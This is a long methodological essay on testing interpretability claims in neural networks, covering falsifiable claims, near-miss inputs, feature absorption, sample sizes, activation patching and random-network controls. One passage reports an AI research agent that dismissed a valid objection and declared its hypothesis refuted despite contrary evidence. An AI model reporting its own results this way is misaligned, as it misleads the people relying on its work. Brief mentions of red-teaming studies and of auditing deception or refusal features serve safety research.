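Interviews could add participants' reasons for choosing their tests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on 22 interviews with people who build methods for attacking language models to expose their weaknesses. The researchers chose interviews partly to learn why people made their decisions, and partly because it is hard to get permission to observe such work on site. A study of interpretability researchers at AI companies would have the same difficulty. Interviews are weaker evidence of which tests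 people run, because people may forget a test or invent a good reason for it afterwards.

Asking researchers to write down rival hypotheses may also prompt them to test those rivals, so participants in such a study might look less biased than researchers usually are. To check for this, the study should include a second group whose code and results are logged automatically and who aren't asked to write down hypotheses. The experimenters could then compare the tests that the two groups run.

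### Whether logs alone could reveal bias

Automatic logs would be much easier to collect than written predictions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a mathematical version of the problem in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, and an observer who sees only the choices tries to work out whether the person is biased.

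They proved that this is impossible for a bias that misreads results at a fixed rate. Suppose two options really succeed 50% and 30% of the time, but the person mistakes one failure in five for a success. The options then seem to succeed 60% and 44% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really did succeed at those rates would make choices with the same pattern, so the observer can only guess which person they are watching, however long they watch.

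In the model, confirmation bias is different because the more confident a person is in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect this bias from the person's choices alone, but they prove that an observer who can intervene will detect it if the person is already confident enough in one option. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually switches to another option, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

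Interpretability logs would usually contain results as well as choices, so the impossibility proof does not apply to them directly. But a log full of positive tests would be ambiguous in a similar way, since it could come from a researcher who avoids unwelcome evidence or from one who chose those tests because the property is probably rare. The two cases would look the same unless the log also recorded what the researcher believed.

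Logs are more useful for detecting confirmation bias when they include written reasoning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research agent that tested a hypothesis on synthetic data it had made. The agent declared the hypothesis refuted because no model scored above 85%. In its log, it considered whether the synthetic data were harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for reasons that did not address the problem. An earlier version of the experiment, with a much stronger signal in the data, had reached 100%. The evaluators diagnosed confirmation bias in favour of the headline "refuted". They could do so because the log contained both the discarded run and the agent's argument for ignoring the objection, whereas a human researcher's log may contain only code and plots.

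A study of human researchers could use the intervention from the mathematical model. Experimenters who knew a component's real function would give participants a plausible but false hypothesis about it and let the hypothesis's predictions fail. They could then count how many failures each participant needed before giving the hypothesis up, and compare this with the number that would justify giving it up, given the participant's initial confidence.

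## Stating the claim and choosing the inputs to test it on

A sound test starts with a written claim that some possible result would contradict, because a researcher can adjust a loosely worded description after a surprising result.

### Sharpening a vague claim

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos start from a very weak claim: "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function." A feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one kind of input, such as curves. No experiment could refute this claim, because nobody can say what a network would look like if these neurons were not its "foundation".

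Leavitt and Morcos's next version predicts that such neurons exist. This could be false, but some might turn up by chance, and a network can contain them without relying on them. A better version predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy, which specifies both an intervention and a result. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also add a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a pattern should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

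A researcher can sharpen the claim about court rulings in the same way.

| Version | Claim about the feature | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | It represents court rulings | No result would contradict it |
| Weak | It is active on some court rulings | A feature for all legal text would pass |
| Average | It is active on court rulings and on nothing else | One stray passage would refute it, and "active" is undefined |
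| Strong | It is active on at least 90% of English passages that report a court's decision, and at least 90% of the passages on which it is active report one | It still needs a rival |

The researcher should also identify the component exactly, for example as unit 512 of a particular sparse autoencoder, and state how high its activation must be to count as active. The claim fails if either share is below 90% in passages the researcher did not use to form it.

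The written claim should distinguish inputs on which it predicts little activity from inputs about which it predicts nothing, since "excluded" could mean either. The strong version predicts little activity on contracts and statutes, so frequent activity there is evidence against it. It makes no prediction about rulings in French, so the feature's activity on them is not evidence for or against it.

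Ordinary words can also leave it unclear which inputs a claim covers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the example of a neuron that supposedly represents "years between 2000 and 2003". They had to decide whether "between" includes the years 2000 and 2003 before they could say which inputs would be errors. For the court feature, the researcher would have to decide whether a newspaper story about a ruling counts. Whoever then sorts the passages should not see the activations.

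### Finding inputs on which a rival disagrees

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary neuron in an English-to-Spanish translation model. The model has to give "the doctor" a gender in Spanish even when the English sentence does not, and this neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the data used to study the neuron, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The hypotheses "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" therefore fit equally well, however many sentences from this dataset the researcher tries. The difference matters because a neuron that responds to doctors would mean the model infers gender from profession.

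To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs sentences that the dataset lacks, such as one about a female doctor and one about a male nurse. The neuron should be active only on the first sentence if it responds to doctors, and only on the second if it responds to men. Activity on both or neither would count against both explanations.

When no rival comes to mind, the researcher can look for one among a few common kinds of mistake.

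| Rival | Example for the court-rulings feature | Inputs that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Something broader | All legal text | Passages on which the feature is active, including weakly |
| Something narrower | Criminal verdicts | Random court rulings of every kind |
| A surface cue | The phrase "the court held" | Other text with the phrase, and rulings without it |
| A quirk of the dataset | Formal prose in one newspaper's archive | Passages from a different source |

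### Cases the claim predicts

To test whether the feature is active on all the text the claim covers, the researcher has to start from court rulings, not from the feature's activations. Huang and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, in this way. They randomly chose 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original project. For each explanation, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence containing each one.

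One evaluation of neuron explanations treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all the inputs it describes and only on those. The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that the explanations described (precision). For example, a neuron supposedly for days of the week was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. The explanations described only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall). The same neuron was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which its explanation didn't cover.

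This test was strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the original project had described high-scoring explanations as accounting for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Still, someone who read "days of the week" and expected the neuron to be active on Thursdays would have been misled.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains one reason sparse autoencoders can produce gaps of this kind. It describes a unit in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that seemed to detect words beginning with S. The unit was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate unit for the word "short" was active instead, and ablation showed that this second unit supplied the model with the information that "short" starts with S.

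Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises activity, so representing "short" with one active unit incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can encode that in the unit for "short" and leave the general unit for words beginning with S inactive. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, more general feature, the general feature's unit became inactive whenever the specific one was present.

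Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A researcher who looks only at words that activate the S unit will never find the gap, because "short" is not among them. Testing the unit on a list of words that begin with S would reveal it quickly. The same gap would be more serious in a feature for deception, because an auditor could take the feature's inactivity as evidence that the model is being honest.

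A quicker check is to have a language model write texts that fit a feature's description and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applied this to labels on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. One label was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to match it did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These texts are positive tests, so they can show that a description is too broad but not that it is too narrow.

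### The whole range of activity

To find inputs that a description leaves out, the researcher has to sample from everything that activates the component. Many descriptions are instead based on the few inputs that activate it most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why the researcher also has to test inputs that don't activate the component. In its example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, which are both pets and animals, so "pet" and "animal" each get a perfect recall of 1. Only the images that leave the neuron inactive show that "animal" is too broad, with a precision of 0.5. "Dog" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67.

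Even with a few random inputs added, a test can easily miss errors that involve rare text. The original scores for the GPT-2 XL explanations came from ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

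Oikarinen and colleagues measured this weakness on real neurons in vision and language models. They took correct labels for what activates each neuron and made them too broad by adding the label to random inputs until about twice as many inputs had it. This should lower the correlation between labels and activity. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the inputs with the strongest activations.

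Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled more widely. They grouped documents by how strongly each activated a feature, with a separate group for documents that did not activate it. A language model wrote a description of the feature from ten documents spread across these groups, then used the description to predict which group each of 50 documents came from. They kept a feature only if the predicted and true groups had a high enough rank correlation.

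A description based only on the strongest activations would probably do badly on this test if the feature's weaker activity had a different cause. A description that is too broad might still do well, because the inactive documents may contain few near misses. Oikarinen and colleagues found that rank correlation often failed to detect overly broad labels, although they did not try this way of sampling. Reporting results for each band separately is also useful, since a feature's weakest activity may have little effect on the model's output.

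### Near misses

A near miss shares the typical wording of the cases the claim covers but lacks the property. For the court feature, one near miss would be a tennis report with the sentence "The court held up well despite the rain." The researcher should also test the reverse, such as a legal ruling retold in everyday language.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used both kinds of test. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But such reasoning also contains unusually many words like "wait" and "but". Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took a few of the words that most activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning.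 Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers had a language model look for counterexamples. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the features, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the activity dropped. No feature met all the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning. They also argue mathematically that sparse autoencoders may favour surface cues, because the penalty on activity is heaviest for content that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and light for a recurring word.

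Inserting words showed that many of these features respond to wording, although Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its largest effect among several ways of inserting words, which raises the count somewhat. The search for counterexamples showed that the remaining features do not strictly track reasoning, but not how often they fail to track it on ordinary text, because someone searching hard enough could find exceptions to almost any description.

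A description can get a perfect score and still be wrong if it isn't tested on near misses. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examines a feature for the concept "search" whose description had perfect scores on two standard automated tests. The paper attributes the scores partly to the use of random text for the inactive examples. Inactive examples with a similar meaning might have included mentions of searching that did not activate the feature.

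Near misses also help when the researcher is still forming the claim. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that an AI model wrote more specific descriptions of neurons in image models when shown images that activated the neuron alongside similar images that did not.

### A different dataset

All these samples can mislead if they come from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that neuron 221 of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, seemed to respond to different things in different datasets. The sentences that most activated it from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels included several in which a character takes out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher with only one of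 these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped there.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the most activating ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in the model's activations, though there was no reason to think these directions were meaningful. Across four datasets, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

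According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, this happens partly because similar sentences have similar activations in BERT, and sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one small neighbourhood of the dataset and resemble each other. So a clear pattern among the sentences that most activate a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

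More recent methods have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which researchers used text in chat format to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. An auditor who plans to monitor a model's refusals with such a feature should test it on every kind of text the model will handle.

Descriptions of attention heads need the same check. Earlier researchers studied head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and called it a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay and colleagues report that an AI agent they built to analyse such heads did not consistently find this pattern. When they checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large and varied collection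 of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

The original label had some basis, since a head with no preference would rarely attend most to the previous token in a long passage. But the label did not specify which text it covered or how often the pattern should appear, so it is unclear whether 42% refutes it. A claim that the head attends most to the previous token in at least 90% of ordinary text would clearly have failed.

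Haklay and colleagues were more explicit when they rechecked 40 heads in another model. Earlier researchers had described these heads as fetching the right object in puzzles about which box contains what. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples and specified what such a head should do in each of three tests. For example, it should usually attend most to the correct object. Some of the heads did not behave as expected, which had been obscured by giving them all the same label.

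### Feature descriptions in 2026

Researchers often start from descriptions that someone else has published, and these are still unreliable. *Follow the Features* (November 2026), a paper on using features to choose training data, looked up its four most important features on the website Neuronpedia. Three had no recorded examples of text that activated them. One of these also had no description, and readers could not check the descriptions of the other two. The fourth feature had both, but its top examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its description. Four features are too few to judge the whole website.

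Zhang and Wang (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders. Some scored well on existing measures even though the features contributing most to the model's computation were harder to interpret and more redundant. An average score over all features can therefore be too favourable. Before relying on an autoencoder, a researcher should separately check the features that matter most for the behaviour being studied.

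### How many cases are enough

Suppose a researcher tests n random cases and the claim passes every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
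| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Twenty passes with no failures are still compatible with a claim that fails one time in seven.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on which cases the researcher sampled. In the earlier collection of 10,000 passages, 100 are about court rulings. If the feature is active on all 100 and the researcher finds it inactive on 300 random passages about other things, it could still be active on 1% of the other 9,900. That is 99 passages, so nearly half of the passages that activate the feature could be about something else. The researcher would discover this almost at once by sampling from the passages that activate the feature, because about half of them would contradict the claim.

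Real features are noisy, so a reasonable claim allows some failures. If 18 of 20 random court rulings activate the feature, the estimate matches the 90% that the claim requires, but the true share could be as low as 72%. If 285 of 300 do, the true share is probably at least 92%, and the claim passes. For the previous-token head, the result was 42% on 150 examples, so the true figure is between about 34% and 50%, and a larger sample would be unlikely to support the label.

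These figures assume that the researcher draws the cases independently from the inputs named in the claim and decides how many to draw before seeing any results. Three hundred sentences made by putting different names into one template are closer to a single case, because a quirk of the template would affect them all.

The calculation also does not apply to near misses, because the researcher chooses them for being difficult. Their failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate on ordinary text, but fewer examples may be enough to decide between two rival hypotheses. In the earlier comparison of "court rulings" with "all legal text", activity on one contract favoured the broader hypothesis by 18 to 1, and activity on a second, unrelated contract would raise the odds to 324 to 1.

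## Choosing interventions and controls

A feature can be active on exactly the passages a hypothesis predicts even if the model doesn't use it. Huang and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 XL that track a concept closely but have little or no effect on the model's predictions. To find out what a component does, a researcher has to change it and see how the output changes.

Positive, negative and target tests all have counterparts among interventions. Take the claim that an attention head copies names into the output.

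| Kind of test | What the researcher does | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Ablates the head on sentences like the one about Mary and John | Mary's lead over John shrinks |
| Negative, on other inputs | Ablates the head on sentences where the next word is not a name | Little change |
| Negative, on other components | Ablates unrelated heads on the sentence about Mary and John | Mary's lead stays about the same |
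| Target | Starts from two sentences that get different answers, and patches every head in turn to see which ones carry the difference | The head is among them |

The negative test on other inputs can refute the claim only if the claim is that the head copies only names. The negative test on other components shows whether the behaviour is fragile. If ablating almost any head shrinks Mary's lead, then seeing it shrink when this head is ablated is no evidence about this head in particular. A researcher who skips the target test may never learn what else produces the answer.

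An intervention can also remove too little or too much. *Position* cites work by Marc Canby and colleagues that treats completeness (removing all of a concept) and selectivity (leaving everything else unchanged) as competing aims. An ablation that removes all information about names may also damage the model's grammar, so a researcher should measure both completeness and selectivity.

### Necessity and sufficiency

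A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour. Both properties depend on the inputs and on what the rest of the network is doing.

Activation patching can test whether a head's information is necessary or sufficient, depending on the direction of the patch. Suppose the researcher runs the model on the original sentence, where the answer is Mary, and on an altered sentence, where Mary gives the drink and the answer is John. Copying a head's activity from the altered run into the original run tests necessity, because Mary's lead over John should shrink if the head's usual information is needed. Copying it from the original run into the altered run tests sufficiency, because Mary should gain on John if that information is enough.

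The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose two heads both send the answer to a later component.

| How the heads work together | Spoil one head in the original run | Restore one head in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Mary still wins | Mary wins |
| Both heads are needed | Mary loses | Mary still loses |

A researcher who only spoils heads one at a time will miss both heads in the top row, and one who only restores them one at a time will miss both in the bottom row.

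Even a positive result usually has another possible explanation.

| Intervention and result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation weakens the behaviour | The component is necessary on these inputs | The replacement value is unnatural and disrupts later layers |
| Activity from the altered run weakens the behaviour | The information that differs between the two inputs is necessary | The mixture of two runs is one that the network never meets |
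| Activity from the original run restores the behaviour | That information is sufficient, given what the two inputs share | The patch switches on a pathway that is normally idle |
| Steering produces the behaviour | The direction is sufficient at that strength | Any push of that size would do the same |

Steering with a direction gives no evidence that the model needs that direction to produce the behavior. Even if adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse, the model may refuse through a different mechanism when it isn't steered. To test whether the model relies on the direction, a researcher can remove it from runs in which the model refuses without steering and check whether the model still refuses.

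An ablation that has little or no effect is ambiguous too, because other components may compensate, as they probably did for the name mover heads. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Before concluding that a component doesn't matter, a researcher should ablate it together with the components that might replace it.

The measure of success can also change the conclusion. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that choosing between logits and probabilities can reorder the components that seem most important. Suppose an ablation lowers Mary's lead over John by two logits, and these are the only plausible answers. If the lead falls from 6 to 4, Mary's probability drops from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it falls from 1 to −1, her probability drops from 73% to 27%. A researcher who is free to pick the measure after seeing the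 results can make the component look important or unimportant.

### A direction that changes the answer without being in use

Directions need more care than whole components, because a researcher can search through endlessly many of them for one that works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can mislead. They studied patches that change a component's activity along only one direction:

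new activity = old activity + (a − b)v

Here v is a direction of length 1, b is the amount of v in the run that the researcher is changing, and a is the amount in the run that supplies the patch.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

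Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in activity from a run where the input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units also changes the output to 5, because the activity goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit is disconnected from the output, but its activity differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant. To a researcher who checked only the output, the network would seem to store x along the diagonal.

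Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. When the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons between these two groups of heads, contributes little to the task as a whole. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions in this MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect.

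| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name mover heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

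A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. Removing the disconnected part barely changes the effect of the residual stream direction, but it removes most of the effect of the MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP even shifted the result slightly toward the right name, which is odd if the MLP carries the information. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and searched again. They found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search could succeed without anything the MLP had learned.

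### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They think a genuine direction need not avoid the disconnected part of the activation space, because ordinary inputs vary there too.

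They support this with the copying network. The third unit is the genuine direction, but only part of it, (0, 0.4, 0.2), can affect the output by itself. Patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that everyone accepts.

This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the whole line it spans, which means scaling it back to length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that scaling would make the problem worse. In the example, scaling gives an output of 5, the full effect. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 small is a better case, since at most 768 of its 3,072 dimensions can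 affect its output.

The reply is stronger on measurement. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and got similar figures, with about 4% of answers flipping for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also note that the right name's lead over the wrong one can halve without changing the model's answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. In GPT-2 small the average lead is much larger, about 3.5 logits or odds of 33 to 1, and halving it reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer. Reporting the original lead, the new lead and the share of flipped answers would have let readers judge for themselves.

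Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, training a direction to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other answer, and would probably fail on new facts. This is a good objection to the experiment on facts, but it does not apply to the experiment on names, which tested directions on new names and sentence templates.

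Both groups expect such directions to be common in MLPs. Part of their disagreement is about which claim the directions support. The patch is some evidence that the MLP could carry the information about name order, but the result for the whole MLP and the search with random weights are evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small uses the patched direction on ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two directions with real effects that cancel out. They find this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating heads. They advise searching in the residual stream, which all information at a given word has to pass through, and checking more than the final output.

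### Interventions that a wrong explanation also passes

An explanation can be incomplete even when every intervention gives the predicted result. This happened with small networks that learn to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. Each network receives two reorderings of five items and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but found instead that its neurons respond to cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, all the permutations that send item 1 to place 5 form a coset. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to its coset,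 so when the neuron fires, the answer is not in that set, and enough neurons together eliminate every answer but one.

They had good evidence that these neurons matter. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 98% and 99% in the other two. Another of their observations distinguished between the two accounts. Neurons for the same coset affected the possible answers in similar ways, with an average correlation of 81%. Neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups often share a matrix representation too, but their correlation was about zero.

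Stander and colleagues then altered the networks to test the coset account, and every result matched their predictions. They write that only these experiments made them confident. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one, so a network cannot solve the task with cosets.

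| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative signals positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. But it also appeared in networks that cannot use cosets, so it was not specific evidence for cosets either. Each of these interventions could have refuted the coset account, but none was likely to if the account was wrong in the way that mattered.

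Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both earlier accounts had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices permute a fixed set of vectors, which produces both the matrix pattern and the cosets. This also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

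The researchers tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how much the real network can differ from it. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than checking every pair of inputs. On 100 networks trained on permutations, the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy every time. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and its program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

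The combined explanation guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks either. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation, even though every network had both of the properties reported earlier. They acknowledge that a low guarantee is weaker evidence than a high one, because a correct but partial explanation can also yield 0% if the program makes pessimistic assumptions about what the explanation leaves out. Checking every input, or proving a tight guarantee about the whole network, is feasible here only because the networks are tiny.

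### When several circuits fit equally well

The two accounts of permutation networks could be reconciled, but sometimes several explanations fit the available evidence, and more evidence of the same kind will not distinguish them. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. In the earlier example of two heads that are each enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only head A reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit with only head B. Running both circuits on a thousand more sentences will not distinguish them if they agree on every sentence.

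Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that many failures in the field arise because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. They cite an earlier study in which Méloux and others searched small networks exhaustively and found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. When many explanations fit, the one a researcher reports depends on the dataset, the search method and its settings. It may also be the one the researcher thought of first, and later tests will seem to confirm it.

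Whether a question has a single answer depends on how the researcher phrases it. The average effect of ablating head A on a given set of sentences is a definite number. That number cannot establish that the model does its copying in head A if head B would do the same copying. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. *Position* describes experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. A claim that a certain feature is a basic unit of the model's computation may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

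When several explanations fit, researchers can either find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, such as ablating head A and checking whether head B's output changes, or make a broader claim that covers all of them, for instance that at least one of the two heads has to carry the name. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain they are among explanations, much as clinical researchers report a range for a drug's effect. A simple way to do this is to run the circuit search several times with different settings and report which components appear every time.

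### Random components, directions and networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Interpretability researchers run the same risk. If ablating an irrelevant head has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for an "important" effect, a search through all 144 heads in GPT-2 small will turn up about seven by chance.

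Random components and directions show how large an effect to expect from nothing in particular. For a steering direction, the researcher could draw 99 random directions of the same length, add each at the same layer and on the same prompts, and count how many shift the output as much as the chosen one. The p-value, which is the chance of such a result if the chosen direction were no different from the rest, is then

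p = (1 + number of random directions that do as well) / (number of random directions + 1)

If none of the random directions does as well, p is 1/100, or 0.01. Random directions can be too easy to beat, though, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. A direction derived the same way for an unrelated concept is a harder comparison. Comparison with random directions can also support a claim. In GPT-2 small, the direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the residual stream had a similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most affects the name mover heads' attention, whereas the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.03.

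If the researcher found the direction by searching, the control should also involve a search, because one trained direction will nearly always outperform 99 untrained ones. Makelov and colleagues used a fairer control by running the search on an MLP with random weights, and it did better there than with the trained weights.

Méloux and colleagues extend this test to whole networks. The researcher keeps the network's architecture, replaces its weights with random ones, applies the same method, and repeats this many times. The formula for p stays the same, with random networks in place of random directions. They tried the test on probes, using 20 randomised versions of each model.

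Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. Random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains, which helps explain this result. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on random networks. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this control, they randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which already held some of this information. The final trained layers still did significantly better than the random ones, so the control did not rule out a real finding.

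With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a single random network did as well as the trained one, the p-value would rise to 0.095. The result for film reviews is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers add nothing, and the advantage over random networks grew in later layers. A researcher who expects a modest effect should use a hundred or more random networks.

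Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produced features that seemed to make sense, in work by Thomas Heap and others (2025) cited by Méloux and colleagues. Text itself has structure, which an autoencoder can pick up from activations that merely scramble the text, so an understandable feature is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". It shows that training made a difference, but not that the explanation is right. The coset account would have passed this test easily. To test that account, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues needed a trained network that performs well by some other mechanism. When a researcher can build such a network, it is the most informative control, because only the mechanism in dispute differs.

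### Testing a whole circuit

A hypothesis about a circuit includes many claims about which components take part and what each sends to the others. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests these claims together. The researcher writes down which differences between inputs matter for each component, then swaps in activity from other inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter under the hypothesis.

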